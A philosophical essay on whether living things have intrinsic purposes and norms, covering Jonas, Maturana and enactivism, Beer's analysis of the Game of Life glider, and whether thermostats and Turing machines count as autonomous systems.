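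Doctors have also been wrong about which conditions are disorders. In the early twentieth century, many believed that older patients needed high blood pressure to force blood through narrowed arteries, so they hesitated to lower it. Later trials showed that lowering it prevented strokes and heart failure. So whether something is a malfunction does not depend simply on what doctors expect or approve of at the time. A deflationist can reply that these doctors were wrong about causes and effects, and that high blood pressure counts as a disorder because patients do not want strokes.

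This second version, based on what people want, is harder to refute. *Biological Organization and Pathology* (Etxeberria 2018) describes a moderate form of the view that judgements about health and disease involve values, in which science aims at objectivity but its knowledge does not reduce to facts free of interests and values. A deflationist can accept this and add that the amount of blood a heart pumps is a plain fact, while calling that amount a failure reflects an interest in keeping the patient alive. The diagnosis is not arbitrary just because it reflects that interest.

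The example of a deep-sea fish whose weak heart nobody will ever examine doesn't settle the question, and neither did the frog with the rotated eye. Barandiaran, following the philosopher Tyler Burge, defines natural norms as standards that hold regardless of anyone's attitude. That doesn't settle it either, because a deflationist will accept the definition and deny that anything meets it.

To refute the deflationist, an enactivist would need a rule for identifying malfunctions that does not use words such as "good", "benefit" or "adequate". The rule would have to determine which system's persistence counts, and how much each part must contribute to it, from the organization of living things alone. It would have to classify weak hearts, spawning salmon and damaged cells plausibly without anyone choosing the system case by case. The enactivist would also have to show that these classifications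 are evaluations and not just predictions about what will last. Barandiaran's proposal comes close to such a rule for the heart, because the needs of the other organs determine how much blood is enough. But it assumes that the animal is the system that counts, which is the very claim in dispute when a cell is damaged.

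## The human observer who sees purposes in other living things

A physiologist can measure how much blood an animal's organs need, but the measurement does not show that a shortfall is bad for the animal. The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that no description of an organism from outside could show this. In his view, people know that life matters to living things because they are living things themselves and have felt what it is to strive.

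Jonas published this view in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He had written a more systematic version over ten years earlier, but American publishers rejected it, and it appeared only in 2016 as *Organism and Freedom*.

### A god who knows only mathematics

In one essay, Jonas imagines a god who made the world and knows it only as matter spread out in space. This god could follow every particle in an animal but, Jonas says, would miss "the point of life itself", which is that an organism is an individual centred on itself. The god would know sight as a series of physical and chemical events, without knowing that there is such a thing as seeing. Jonas concludes that a purely mathematical description of nature leaves something out, and that "life can be known only by life".

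For Jonas, metabolism is the outward sign of what a purely physical description of an organism leaves out. An organism has to keep replacing its matter to go on existing, whereas a stone stays the same stone by keeping the same matter. Jonas therefore calls an organism's identity something it achieves by its own activity. Because it can never finish this work, he thinks it is always oriented towards the future. Its goal is to keep the process going, not to reach a final state, since the final state of every organism is death.

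Jonas says that organisms are concerned with their own being. Heidegger had applied the idea of concern only to human existence, and Jonas extends it to all living things. Concern in this sense is practical engagement with things, and it need not be conscious.

Hverven and Netland (2021), in *Projection or encounter?*, show that the account of metabolism is only one part of Jonas's case. They reconstruct the whole as five claims:

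1. Scientists leave purposes out of their explanations as a matter of method. They have not discovered that there are none.
2. People cannot deny that they have purposes without contradicting themselves in practice.
3. Humans are related by descent to all other organisms, which makes it implausible that only humans have purposes.
4. Metabolism, which all organisms share, marks out the things that have them.
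5. People recognize that other organisms are purposive by actually encountering them.

The first three claims challenge the view that nature has no purposes, but they leave open whether a bacterium has any. Even the fourth, which seems closest to a biological answer, may not settle this, because a flame also keeps its shape while matter passes through it. Jonas knew this. He wrote in *Organism and Freedom* that organisms keep their form as waves and flames do, and that a true individual needs an "internal identity" behind the form. He accepted that no analysis of the physical evidence will ever reveal such an identity, and thought that we assume it because we know it in our own case.

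Jonas did not think anyone could deduce purposes from the facts of metabolism alone. Philosophers who want to derive purposes from the biology of self-production therefore cannot easily rely on him.

### What enactivists took from Jonas

*Phenomenology and Naturalism in Autopoietic and Radical Enactivism* (Kee, 2018) describes a gap that enactivists had to fill. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Varela, Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch set out to connect the sciences of mind with lived experience. They used a computer simulation to illustrate how a very simple system could give significance to its surroundings, but admitted that this was far from interpretation that depends on experience.

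In *Mind in Life* (2007), Thompson uses the theory of autopoiesis to describe cognition in every organism from the outside. He then draws on Merleau-Ponty's account of animal behaviour, which includes the animal's experience. Merleau-Ponty never discussed single cells, so Thompson turns to Jonas, who applied ideas such as freedom, meaning and mortality to even the simplest organisms, though only to a minimal degree.

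Weber and Varela had already used Jonas in this way to support their inference that a cell, because it has an identity, also has a point of view. Di Paolo takes up Jonas's phrase "inside knowledge" for what people know about life from being alive. He says metabolism creates its own norm because it separates what is relevant to an organism's viability from what isn't. He also calls metabolism the simplest thing in nature that parallels the basis of our own existence.

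The argument depends mostly on that parallel, because a flame is selective too. If dividing the relevant from the irrelevant amounts to a norm in a cell but not in a flame, it is because a cell's situation resembles ours, and someone has to show that the resemblance is close enough to justify treating them differently.

### The charge of anthropomorphism

In *Lived Experience and Cognitive Science* (2016), Villalobos and Ward criticize this use of Jonas. They argue that Jonas infers what all organisms experience from what humans experience, and that this is anthropomorphism. This is a particular problem for enactivists, who hope to give cognitive science a new paradigm, because scientists do not accept unexplained purposes in nature. Villalobos and Ward conclude that enactivists must either drop Jonas's inference or work out another conception of science that has room for it.

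Villalobos and Ward would stop crediting every organism with a faint version of human concern. They propose to fit the study of lived experience into Maturana's theory of living systems, where researchers could still investigate human experience and its roots in biology.

Hverven and Netland object that Villalobos and Ward mistake a rule of method for a discovery. Jonas wrote that the exclusion of purposes is "a methodological principle guiding inquiry", not a result of research. An experimenter who looks only for the earlier events that produced an effect will not find a purpose, whether or not there is one. Hverven and Netland think it is a mistake to treat the results of this method as a complete description of nature.

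They are right about what science has shown. But Villalobos and Ward also call the ban on unexplained purposes an assumption of method, so the two sides are closer than they seem. Villalobos and Ward's main complaint in 2016 was that enactivists cannot break this rule and still do cognitive science. Jonas could accept that. On Hverven and Netland's reading, he wanted what people know before they do any science to inform their picture of nature, but he never asked scientists to put purposes into their theories. The complaint is harder for enactivists to accept, because they want their account of purpose to be part of a science.

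*Phenomenological Teleology and Human Interactivity*, one of several commentaries that *Constructivist Foundations* published on the paper, replies that enactivists do try to justify their claims about purpose with rigorous science, and that they pay too little attention to human experience, not too much. Closure and adaptivity are the obvious candidates for a scientific justification, since biologists can investigate both without consulting their own feelings.

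However, Hverven and Netland point to a difficulty with any such justification. Before a biologist can prove that a cell has purposes, she needs some idea of what would count as evidence. She can measure how fast a cell responds to a fall in its energy supply, but she has to know what striving is before she can call this response striving. If she knows that from her own life, the scientific argument depends on the inference it was meant to replace.

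Another commentary, *Sweeping Anthropomorphism Under the MAT*, argues that the word "anthropomorphism" is ambiguous, that Villalobos and Ward are open to the charge themselves, and that they need to say more about why anthropomorphism conflicts with science. The word has at least two uses. It can mean mistakenly crediting something with what only people and perhaps some animals can do, as a driver does when she thinks her car is sulking. It can also mean giving a word from human life a wider use, as physicists legitimately do with "work". To show that Jonas makes the driver's mistake, a critic must already know that bacteria have no purposes. It is easy to show that he borrows words from human life, but Maturana does too. His account of living things relies on an observer who draws distinctions, and the observers he had in mind were human.

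*Modern Anthropomorphism and Phenomenological Method* accepts the label "anthropomorphism" and defends a "modern" form of it, which seems at first sight compatible with today's varied life sciences. The commentary also holds that phenomenology, the philosophical study of lived experience, is closely tied to this anthropomorphism. Villalobos and Ward, however, ask what entitles enactivists to say that organisms really have purposes. They never objected to describing organisms as if they had them. Someone who studies play in dogs may need words that someone who studies enzymes does not, but that difference doesn't answer their question.

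### Meeting another living thing

All of this assumes that people infer other organisms' purposes from their own. The French philosopher Renaud Barbaras thinks Jonas's inference fails. As he reads Jonas, we first identify living things by an external process, metabolism, and then attribute to them an inner life based on our own. Barbaras says that the external process gives us no grounds for doing so.

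Hverven and Netland answer that Jonas wrote his book to get away from this split between an outside and an inside. For him, a purely physical account of metabolism is an abstraction from bodies that people have already encountered as living. Even a convinced materialist, he says, relies on such encounters to find the organisms she then studies as mechanisms. *Encounter and Otherness* also finds the charge of projection misguided in some respects. But it argues that *The Phenomenon of Life* says too little about encounters with others, and looks to the rejected manuscript for a better account.

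The commentary *Can the Lived Experience of Living Beings Be Approached through Inference?* (2016) reaches a similar view from a different starting point. It rejects both the inference that Villalobos and Ward find in Jonas and the one they take from Maturana, and recommends starting with our basic experience of being alive.

This is plausible for human beings. A small child does not first discover that she has aims and then work out that her mother probably has them too. Jonas himself held that people come to know themselves only in a community where they recognize that others have purposes. If he is right, people do not come to understand one another as lone observers who project their inner lives onto the world.

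The appeal to encounter is less helpful with bacteria, which nobody encounters without a microscope. What people see in an encounter is also not always there. Viewers of a simple cartoon will readily say that one triangle is chasing another. A bean shoot looks inert to someone standing beside it but seems to grope for a support in a time-lapse film. The plant is the same in both cases, so at least one of these impressions must be misleading, and we cannot find out which by looking harder.

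Hverven and Netland see a further problem with Jonas's view, even if encounters are indispensable. Jonas treats purpose and inner life as matters of degree, and the degree seems to depend on how closely an organism resembles a human. An octopus would then have less of a point of view than a monkey simply because it is less like us. Hverven and Netland think Jonas overlooks the importance of difference in our encounters with other forms of life.

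### The observer's own purposes

The deflationist position has a difficulty of its own. Maturana and Varela placed purposes in the observer's domain of description. But people describe things for reasons, often to communicate, and communicating is one of the clearest examples of acting with an aim.

Jonas claims that people who argue that there are no purposes contradict themselves, because they are trying to convince others and so have a purpose. Hverven and Netland call this a performative contradiction.

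Some contradictions of this kind are decisive. If a man says aloud "I am not speaking", his speaking makes the sentence false. Arguing against purposes is similar only if arguing requires really having a purpose, and a thorough sceptic would deny that it does. The sceptic could say that his brain produces sentences, that these sentences change what other brains do, and that "trying to convince" is a convenient name for the whole process.

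Few deflationists go that far, because doing so threatens a regress. Suppose Ana says that a bacterium is after sugar. If her purpose in saying so exists only because Ben ascribes it to her, and Ben ascribes it for some purpose, then Ben needs an observer too. The regress ends if ascribing a purpose does not itself require a purpose. But then a deflationist has to explain what makes Ana's sentence about the bacterium rather than just a noise. Hverven and Netland think that utterances with no aim would have no meaning. That needs more argument, since tree rings carry information about a tree's age even though nobody put them there to inform anyone. Still, Ana can be mistaken about the bacterium in a way that a tree cannot be mistaken about its age. A sceptic about human purposes needs an account of how sentences can be true or false that does not rely on what speakers are trying to do.

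Abramova and Villalobos (2015) offer deflationists a less drastic answer. They consider a theory on which simple organisms are directed at things around them without representing those things correctly or incorrectly. The theory holds that an organism responds to some things and not to others, and that its response is aimed at the things it responds to. They reply that nonliving things are selective too, and that observers supply the aim. Living beings, they write, are "essentially machines composed of chains of deterministic processes". However, they think language gives content and intentionality (being about something) a place in human life.

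On this view the regress does not begin, because people who share a language need no further observer to give them purposes. Similarly, nobody could keep or break a promise before there was a practice of promising, but people now really do keep and break promises, without needing an outside observer to make this so.

Babies are a problem for this answer. A ten-month-old who cannot yet talk will reach around an obstacle to get a toy she wants. A deflationist could describe her reaching as mechanism until she joins the practice of giving and asking for reasons, but then has to explain why the same movement counts as purposive two years later. Learning to talk also seems to require having some purposes already. To learn the word "ball", a child has to follow what an adult is pointing at, and pointing is hard to understand without some grasp of what the adult is trying to show.

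Hverven and Netland object more generally that language cannot explain so much, and that such a wide gap between humans and other organisms is hard to believe when all of them share an evolutionary history and a metabolism. Kee has a similar worry about the distinction the philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin draw between basic minds and minds that have absorbed a culture and its language. Kee thinks the category of basic minds lumps together a vast range of behaviour and experience.

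A deflationist might instead allow that purposes are real but appeared late in evolution, perhaps with certain kinds of nervous system. Jonas thought Darwin had made such a break hard to believe, and Hverven and Netland say the burden of proof now falls on anyone who treats human purposes as an exception. But gradual descent does not mean that ancestors had a small amount of everything their descendants have. Latin turned into French so slowly that parents and children could always understand one another, yet the ancient Romans spoke no French at all. Evolution makes it unlikely that purposes arrived in a single generation, but it is compatible with there having been none for the first two billion years of life.

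Both this option and the appeal to language create a problem for the deflationist, though. According to Maturana, what happens in a human brain depends on its structure just as strictly as what happens in a cell. If people nevertheless have purposes, then something can be entirely a mechanism and still have them. So pointing out that a bacterium is a mechanism doesn't show that it lacks purposes. A deflationist also has to name something that people have and bacteria lack, and explain why purposes depend on it. If people have goals, strict naturalism's general claim that nothing in nature has any is also false, because people are part of nature.

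Villalobos and Palacios, who defend the view that cognition is something people ascribe to certain systems by convention, acknowledge a closely related problem. If cognition is only ascribed, they say, it is not easy to explain our own real ability to ascribe anything. They call the problem interesting and important but leave it unsolved, and suggest that the work of Abramova and Villalobos contains some clues.

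None of this gives bacteria purposes. It does remove one reason for thinking that they could not have any.

### Between Jonas and Maturana

Kee wants to keep the study of lived experience in enactivism without relying on Jonas. Kee objects that enactivists use the term "sense-making" for both sentient and non-sentient organisms. They explain the term using ideas drawn from human experience, such as concern and significance, but add that a bacterium may well experience nothing, which leaves it unclear what "concern" means in that case.

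Kee recommends Merleau-Ponty as a better guide. In *The Structure of Behavior*, Merleau-Ponty argued that animals' flexible behaviour does not fit a simple stimulus-response pattern, because what a situation means to an animal depends on its interests, history and abilities. His examples include insects, spiders, fish and birds, and every animal he discusses has a central nervous system. Kee would reserve sense-making for sentient creatures and start with those most closely related to us, where the evidence is best, before moving to more distant ones.

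Limiting sense-making to sentient animals avoids having to find significance in the life of a cell. It also fits ordinary judgment, since most people are far surer that a dog wants to go out than that a bacterium wants sugar. But which animals make sense of their surroundings then depends on which are sentient, and that is very uncertain for worms or snails. This view also gives up much of what the argument from self-production was meant to establish. An oak tree produces itself as thoroughly as a dog does, so if only the dog makes sense of its surroundings, self-production cannot explain the difference.

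Other philosophers keep the wide scope of enactivism but treat it as a different kind of theory. Shaun Gallagher has suggested treating it as a philosophy of nature, meaning a general picture of how minds fit into the world, rather than as a research programme that competes with others. Russell Meyer and Nick Brancazio similarly distinguish "utopian" enactivism, which aims at such a picture and a coherent one, from "scientific" enactivism, which tries to contribute models and experiments. Philosophers judge utopian enactivism by whether it is convincing as philosophy, while scientists judge scientific enactivism by whether it is useful to them.

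This distinction would greatly weaken Villalobos and Ward's 2016 criticism, because a picture of nature does not have to follow every rule of laboratory science. But enactivists could no longer present their claims about purpose as findings about cells. They would have to defend them as the best way to make sense of biology and human experience together, and deflationists can make the same claim for a picture without purposes.

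Dave Ward has since become more sympathetic to enactivism. In *Utopian and Scientific Enactivism*, Ward (2023) agrees with Meyer and Brancazio that enactivists should distinguish the two projects more clearly, and complains that many of them still attack an outdated version of cognitive science instead of offering detailed models of their own. But he doubts that the projects can stay separate, because scientists who study the mind start from an everyday understanding of thought and experience, and their findings gradually change that understanding. He finds the case for this view compelling, and says that on his "more enactivist days" he thinks it is the only workable form of naturalism about the mind.

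Ward also says that the enactive approach leaves open what "nature" means and does not simply equate it with whatever the natural sciences currently describe. On the view he now finds compelling, nobody could assume in advance that natural phenomena have goals or, as strict naturalists do, that they have none. Human experience would count as evidence about what nature contains, but it would take a further argument to conclude that a bacterium has goals.

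## The glider in Conway's Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway invented and Martin Gardner made famous in *Scientific American*, contains patterns that keep re-forming themselves. Anyone with squared paper can work out everything that happens to these patterns, so any purposes they have can't lie in some unknown process. By contrast, nobody knows everything that happens inside a bacterium, so someone can always suspect that its purposes lie in unknown chemistry.

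The game takes place on an endless grid of squares, each of which is alive or dead. (Most writers call the squares cells, which invites confusion with living cells.) Every square has eight neighbours, counting the diagonal ones. At each step all the squares change at once, by two rules:

- A live square stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it dies.
- A dead square comes alive if exactly three of its neighbours are alive. Otherwise it stays dead.

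The glider is a pattern of five live squares. On an otherwise empty grid it develops like this, with X for a live square and a dot for a dead one:

```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3   Step 4
.X..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..X.     X.X.     ..X.     .X..     ..X.
XXX.     .XX.     X.X.     ..XX     ...X
....     .X..     .XX.     .XX.     .XXX
```

At the start, the top square has only one live neighbour, so it dies. The dead square under the middle of the bottom row has three, so it comes alive. After four steps the original shape is back, one square further down and to the right. The squares never move, and only one of the five original live squares is alive at step 4. A glider therefore keeps its form while the squares that make it up change, much as a living cell persists while its molecules are replaced.

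### Adding a square and deleting one

Suppose someone adds a live square two places to the left of the bottom row's left end. It has no live neighbours, so it dies at the next step. The dead squares between it and the glider have only two live neighbours each, so none of them comes alive. After that step, the grid is the same as it would have been without the addition.

Now suppose someone deletes the glider's top square instead:

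```
Start    Step 1   Step 2   Step 3
..X.     ..X.     .XX.     .XX.
XXX.     .XX.     .XX.     X..X
....     .X..     .XX.     .XX.
```

The only immediate effect is on the square at the left of the glider's middle row, which stays dead because it now has two live neighbours instead of the three it needs to come alive. Two steps later the pattern is a ring of six live squares, called a beehive. Each live square in the ring has exactly two live neighbours and no dead square has exactly three, so the beehive stays the same unless something else reaches it.

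People naturally say that the glider survived the addition and that the deletion killed it. A deflationist will reply that neither rule refers to gliders. On this view, each square responded to its neighbours as it would have anywhere on the grid, and people call one outcome a death because they were following the moving shape.

An enactivist can fairly answer that the glider is a unit whether or not anyone follows it. Its live squares keep producing the arrangement that produces the next one, whereas five live squares scattered across the grid all die at the next step. So a self-maintaining pattern really ended when the top square was deleted. But the deletion also started another, the beehive. Turney (2021), in *Evolution of Autopoiesis and Multicellularity in the Game of Life*, counts unchanging patterns such as the beehive as autopoietic, along with patterns that repeat in place and patterns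 that travel. If lasting is what matters, nothing was lost, since the beehive can last as long as any glider. The deletion caused a loss only by the standard of the glider's own continuation, and the question is whether the glider has such a standard or people apply one to it.

### Every disturbance a glider can survive

The cognitive scientist Randall Beer has studied the glider more thoroughly than anyone else in this debate. In *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* (2014), he applies Maturana and Varela's theory to it. The glider's five live squares can produce the next shape only if the squares around them are dead, so Beer counts those dead squares as part of the glider and treats them as its boundary. Each glider then has 22 squares, five alive and 17 dead.

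Another 24 squares surround the glider. Each can be alive or dead, so there are 2^24, or 16,777,216, possible surroundings. Beer tried all of them on each of the glider's two basic shapes, the "wedge" it has at the start and the "rocket" it has one step later. Its other forms are rotations or mirror images of these. He counted the glider as surviving if the next step produced any proper glider, including its boundary.

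Almost all surroundings destroy the glider. The wedge survives in 72,440 of the possible surroundings and the rocket in only 22,496. The live square added on the left is one of 8,320 surroundings, including the completely empty one, that make no difference to the wedge. But a single live square two places below the middle of the bottom row destroys the wedge. It gives the square between them a fourth live neighbour, so that square stays dead, and the squares on either side of it come alive instead.

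Other surroundings change the glider without destroying it. Some turn it back the way it came, which an observer might describe as recoiling. In three cases that Beer illustrates, one glider lasts a single step after turning, another lasts three, and another continues indefinitely. When he let the surroundings develop by the rules of the game, the wedge survived a second step in only 4,458 of the 72,440 arrangements it had survived for one step, and it lasted more than ten steps in 2,241. *Resilient Life* (2020) reports disturbing a large number of other patterns in the game in various ways and finding that resilience is rare.

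Maturana and Varela use "cognitive domain" for the set of interactions that a system can undergo without losing its identity. Beer concedes that this is an unusual use of "cognitive" and that "domain of interactions" would be more neutral. He has mapped which surroundings a glider survives and what each of them does to it. Because this account of the facts is complete, the glider is a good test of the argument from self-production. No further discovery about the glider could favor either side of the argument.

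### A closed network of processes

Surviving some disturbances does not show that a glider produces itself, since a brick survives some too. Beer analyzed self-production in a 2015 article. *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles* (Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul, 2024) summarizes and extends that analysis. It treats each application of the rules to a three-by-three patch as a process, comparable to a chemical reaction. A process can bring the central square to life, kill it, keep it alive or keep it dead. The square's resulting state is then part of the patches on which the next processes depend.

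Beer traced these links for a glider on an empty grid and obtained a network whose processes depend on one another in a circle. The later version, which also covers gliders that meet other patterns, contains 352 processes and 5,912 links. Thirty-two of the processes contribute nothing further to the circle, and Beer and colleagues compare their products to waste that the glider sheds. They can work out from this network alone which surroundings the glider survives, and the answer matches what Beer had found by trying every case.

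So the glider has a closed organization in a precise sense, though a much more limited one than a cell's. A cell's ribosomes assemble enzymes that would not otherwise exist, whereas the game supplies every square in advance and applies the same rules to each, whatever patterns are present. A glider affects only which squares are alive. *Biological Organisation and Viability* (Gaul, 2025) reports that by 2002 Maturana held that autopoiesis could exist only among molecules, so he would not have called the glider autopoietic. Beer calls the glider a toy model. But an argument from closed organization to purpose should work wherever there is closed organization, or its defenders should say what else it needs.

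### What Beer says about good and bad

Beer is cautious about norms. He writes that a glider's network of processes divides its surroundings into those that preserve the glider and those that destroy it, which he calls "good" and "bad" for the glider, using the quotation marks himself. He adds that this division is not an objective property of the game's universe and exists only because the glider does. He thinks it brings a "subjective or phenomenal aspect" even into this simple model, but he does not claim that a glider tries to survive or has purposes.

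The division depends on the glider, just as what counts as food for an organism depends on its metabolism. But a lock also divides keys into those that open it and those that do not, and that does not make the keys matter to the lock.

Beer goes somewhat further in answering Di Paolo's objection that self-production is all or nothing. He points out that disturbances the glider survives can leave it in different states, and that these states differ in which disturbances the glider can survive next. He concludes that the states "implicitly constitute different valuations of its situation".

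This gives a ranking, but a strange one. The wedge can survive more than three times as many surroundings as the rocket. An undisturbed glider alternates between the two shapes, so by this ranking it would be worse off at every other step, even on an empty grid where nothing could harm it. Ranking by how much longer the glider will actually last avoids this result. But a glider in either shape lasts forever on an empty grid, so this second method ranks the two shapes equally there.

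Gaul, whose thesis extends Beer's work to other grid games, keeps the words "good" and "bad" in a different way, using them to summarize what a system does, given the alternatives open to it, without implying a purpose. On this view, low levels of nutrients are bad for a bacterium because it avoids them. Gaul says that such values are real but are grounded in the system's way of life and need not match anything inside it. A deflationist could accept nearly all of this. The view also implies that very little is good or bad for a glider, because a glider avoids nothing. When two gliders meet on an otherwise empty grid, either at least one disintegrates or both continue unaffected.

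### Adding precariousness

Most enactivists do not want to credit gliders with purposes, and they have a principled reason not to. Villalobos and Dewhurst (2017) explain in *Enactive autonomy in computational systems* that closure, as Varela defined it in 1979, is a formal property that abstract models such as the Game of Life may have. Enactivists therefore require a truly autonomous system to be precarious as well.

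Di Paolo developed this requirement in his 2009 article *Extended life*. A process is precarious if it would run down once the network it belongs to stopped sustaining it, with other conditions unchanged. An enzyme in a cell meets this requirement because it eventually breaks down and only the cell's other processes replace it. The requirement also addresses a weakness in the original definition of autopoiesis, which, as Gaul notes, admits trivial networks in which no process needs the others to continue. The game's static patterns have long raised the same concern. In an exchange in the newsletter *The Observer*, Conor Doherty judged that an unchanging block of live squares was organizationally closed but "not really" autopoietic.

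Whether the glider is precarious depends on which kind of fragility one means. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish three kinds, systemic, processual and thermodynamic, and illustrate each with the glider. In each case they ask which features of a system its definition fixes and which emerge from something else. Emergent features can fall apart unless something maintains them.

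Systemic fragility is a property of the whole, and a glider clearly has it. In a textbook exercise about orbits, a planet is a single point that nothing in the exercise can break up. The squares and rules of the Game of Life are fixed in the same way, but gliders are not. A glider exists only while live squares stand in the right relations, and the deletion of the top square shows that it can fall apart into something that is no longer a glider.

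Only some of the separate processes pass the test. Keeping a square alive depends on the rest of the glider, because any of the five live squares would die at the next step without the other four. But the 17 dead squares of the boundary would stay dead forever even if the whole glider vanished from an otherwise empty grid. Most of what Beer counts as the glider would therefore persist in the glider's absence, whereas a cell's membrane would not persist without the cell.

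The glider looks least like an organism in its relation to energy. A bacterium decays if it stops taking in energy. The standard game has no energy, and a glider on an empty grid goes on for ever without taking anything in. Collisions can destroy it, but it does not wear out. An enactivist who defines precariousness as the constant tendency to decay that organisms hold off by their own activity can reasonably say that the glider is at best a model of precariousness.

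This is a good reason to distinguish gliders from bacteria, but it does not distinguish bacteria from all nonliving things. *Enactivism and the Origins of Life* (2016) attributes precariousness, which it describes as the possibility of death, to hurricanes and sand dunes, and concludes that life is an extreme example of a wider phenomenon. An enactivist who wants to exclude hurricanes has to combine precariousness with closure or adaptivity.

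### A norm, or only an end

If nothing could end a system, it would be pointless to say that anything helped it continue. A system that can end has conditions for continuing. If it is also precarious in Di Paolo's sense, its own activity helps to meet those conditions from moment to moment, which helps explain why Jonas called an organism's identity an achievement.

But the fact that something can end does not imply that it ought not to. A sandcastle can end, and so can a traffic jam, which lasts only while arriving cars keep braking for the cars ahead. The inference is no easier to make for a system whose processes sustain one another. A glider's live squares would die without their neighbours, which explains why the glider falls apart when one of them goes but gives no reason to think that falling apart is a failure.

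Evolution can't give a glider purposes or norms either, though it might give them to a bacterium. No process of selection has favoured the gliders that last. Gliders arise from random starting patterns, and Beer's *An Investigation into the Origin of Autopoiesis* explains changes in their numbers by how often the grid creates, preserves and destroys them.

An observer also has some choice about when a glider has ended. Beer and colleagues count it as destroyed if its organization is disrupted to any degree. They acknowledge that an observer could instead count it as surviving if it re-formed immediately, which would move the line between life and death. Gaul gives the example of a block of live squares. Nearby live squares cause two extra squares to come alive in the block's boundary, and a step later the ordinary block is back. One can say that the block survived, or that it ended and another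 replaced it. If continuing is the standard, then an observer who decides what counts as continuing has helped to set the standard. This worry has limits, because no reasonable choice makes a beehive a glider, and biologists don't doubt that organisms die even though they disagree about exactly when some of them do.

An enactivist might still hold that a norm simply is a closed and precarious organization and needs no further explanation. If systemic fragility is enough for precariousness, the beehive was a bad outcome for the glider, and a pattern drawn on squared paper has interests, which few enactivists would accept. If a tendency to decay is also required, the glider has no interests. But then the same event could destroy two systems with the same circular organization and be bad only for the one that had also been using up energy. Enactivists would need to explain why destruction is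 bad only for a system that tends to run down.

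## The thermostat and the Turing machine

Thermostats and computers use energy and wear out, so enactivists can't dismiss them as abstractions the way they can dismiss the glider, a pattern on squared paper. If these machines meet the conditions that are supposed to give organisms purposes, either the machines have purposes too or the conditions are not enough.

In *Mind in Life*, Thompson contrasts self-determining systems, such as a cell, an animal, an ant colony or a person, with a cash machine, which people control from outside. He also counts traditional computers as controlled from outside, because they process inputs into outputs. In his view, an autonomous system has no inputs or outputs "in the usual sense", and outside events disturb it but do not determine its response.

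Villalobos and Dewhurst find two claims in this contrast. One is that nothing outside an organism can specify what it does. The other is that the organism's activity forms a loop, with no point where inputs enter or outputs leave. They argue that both can be true of a computer.

### Pressing the buttons

The claim about instructions comes from Maturana's structural determinism, which he applied to machines as well as organisms. What counts as a disturbance to either depends on its structure. Pressing the buttons of a cash machine triggers a series of changes that end with banknotes rather than a train ticket because of how the machine is built. Villalobos and Dewhurst add that a light touch of a finger changes the state of a mobile phone but not of a marble table.

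If self-determination means only this, the cash machine has it. Thompson could reply that the bank still controls the machine, because its engineers built it so that certain buttons would have certain results. Maturana's thesis allows this kind of control, since anyone who knows a system's structure can choose triggers that produce the result they want. But people can control organisms in the same way. An experimenter can lead a bacterium across a dish with any molecule that fits its sugar receptor. The main difference is that no engineer built the bacterium, so what matters may be where a system's structure comes from, not how the system responds to triggers.

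### Two thermostats

A simple thermostat has a radiator, a metal strip that bends as the temperature changes, and a wire connecting the two. Villalobos and Dewhurst imagine two ways of installing it.

Suppose the strip is in one house and the radiator in another. When the first house gets cold, the radiator heats the second. This has no effect on the strip, so the system is open. An effect enters at the strip, passes along the wire and leaves at the radiator.

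Now suppose both are in the same house. The radiator warms the air, the air warms the strip, and the strip turns the radiator off until the air cools. The air carries an effect from radiator to strip, just as the wire carries one from strip to radiator. The residents call the temperature reading the input and the heat the output because they care about the air. Villalobos and Dewhurst think it would be equally correct to call the radiator the input device and the strip the output device. They do not deny that a thermostat is physically distinct from the air around it, or that the air in other houses lies outside the loop.

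If a closed loop of sensing and acting were enough for a purpose, someone could give a thermostat a purpose by moving its radiator next door, without changing any of the parts.

Unlike the open thermostat, the closed one corrects departures from a set temperature. In *Genealogies of organizational closure*, Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026) describe how, in 1943, two founders of cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines, made such correction the mark of goal-directed behaviour. Norbert Wiener was interested in anti-aircraft guns that correct their aim, and Arturo Rosenblueth in a tremor that affects deliberate movements. Rubin and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback is often confused with organizational closure, by which they mean closure of production. A thermostat has the feedback but not the closure, because it makes neither its strip nor its radiator.

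### Reading and writing on a tape

Alan Turing described an imaginary computing machine in 1936. Given enough time and tape, it can calculate anything that an ordinary computer can. The tape consists of squares, each with a symbol on it. A head reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a control unit is always in one of a limited number of states. The symbol under the head and the current state together determine what the machine does next. These are the complete rules for a small machine with two states, A and B:

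| State | Reads | Writes | Moves | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | Right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | Left | B |
| B | 0 | 1 | Left | A |
| B | 1 | 1 | Right | Stop |

If the machine starts in state A on a tape of 0s, it stops after six steps. The parentheses show where the head is.

```
Start     0   0  (0)  0    A
Step 1    0   0   1  (0)   B
Step 2    0   0  (1)  1    A
Step 3    0  (0)  1   1    B
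Step 4   (0)  1   1   1    A
Step 5    1  (1)  1   1    B
Step 6    1   1  (1)  1    Stop
```

In 1998, A. J. Wells pointed out that Turing based his machine on a person calculating with pencil and paper. The control unit and head correspond to the person with the pencil, and the tape corresponds to the paper, which belongs to the person's surroundings. Villalobos and Dewhurst follow Wells in treating the tape as part of the machine's surroundings, although people usually treat it as part of the machine, like a computer's memory.

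On this reading, the machine acts on its surroundings and senses the results. At step 3 the small machine reads a 1 that it wrote at step 1, so it moves left. If it had found a 0, it would have moved right. What it reads depends on what it has written and where it has moved, which in turn depend on what it has read. The machine therefore forms a loop with its tape, as the thermostat does with the air.

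Villalobos and Dewhurst compare this with an open machine, which reads one tape but writes on and moves along another. If the small machine worked this way, with its reader resting on a 0, the reader would never read what the machine wrote. The machine would keep writing 1s on the second tape forever, alternately stepping right and left.

The machine is also self-determining in Maturana's sense. If a mark is too faint for its sensor, nothing happens. If the sensor detects a 1, the response depends on the machine's own state and rules. This machine moves left in state A and stops in state B, but one with other rules might do something else.

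A general-purpose computer looks like an exception because the program it reads seems to control it. Villalobos and Dewhurst answer that the same program would have no power over a machine that was built differently. This is true, but a soldier who understands an order in English is still under orders, even though the same order would have no power over a soldier who knows no English. Their argument shows that a computer can be self-determining in Maturana's sense, but also that somebody else can control a system that is self-determining in this sense.

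### A computer that finds its own fuel

Enactivists also require an autonomous system to be precarious, meaning that its processes would run down without the network they belong to. An ordinary computer fails this test because its power supply keeps it running whether its calculations are right or wrong.

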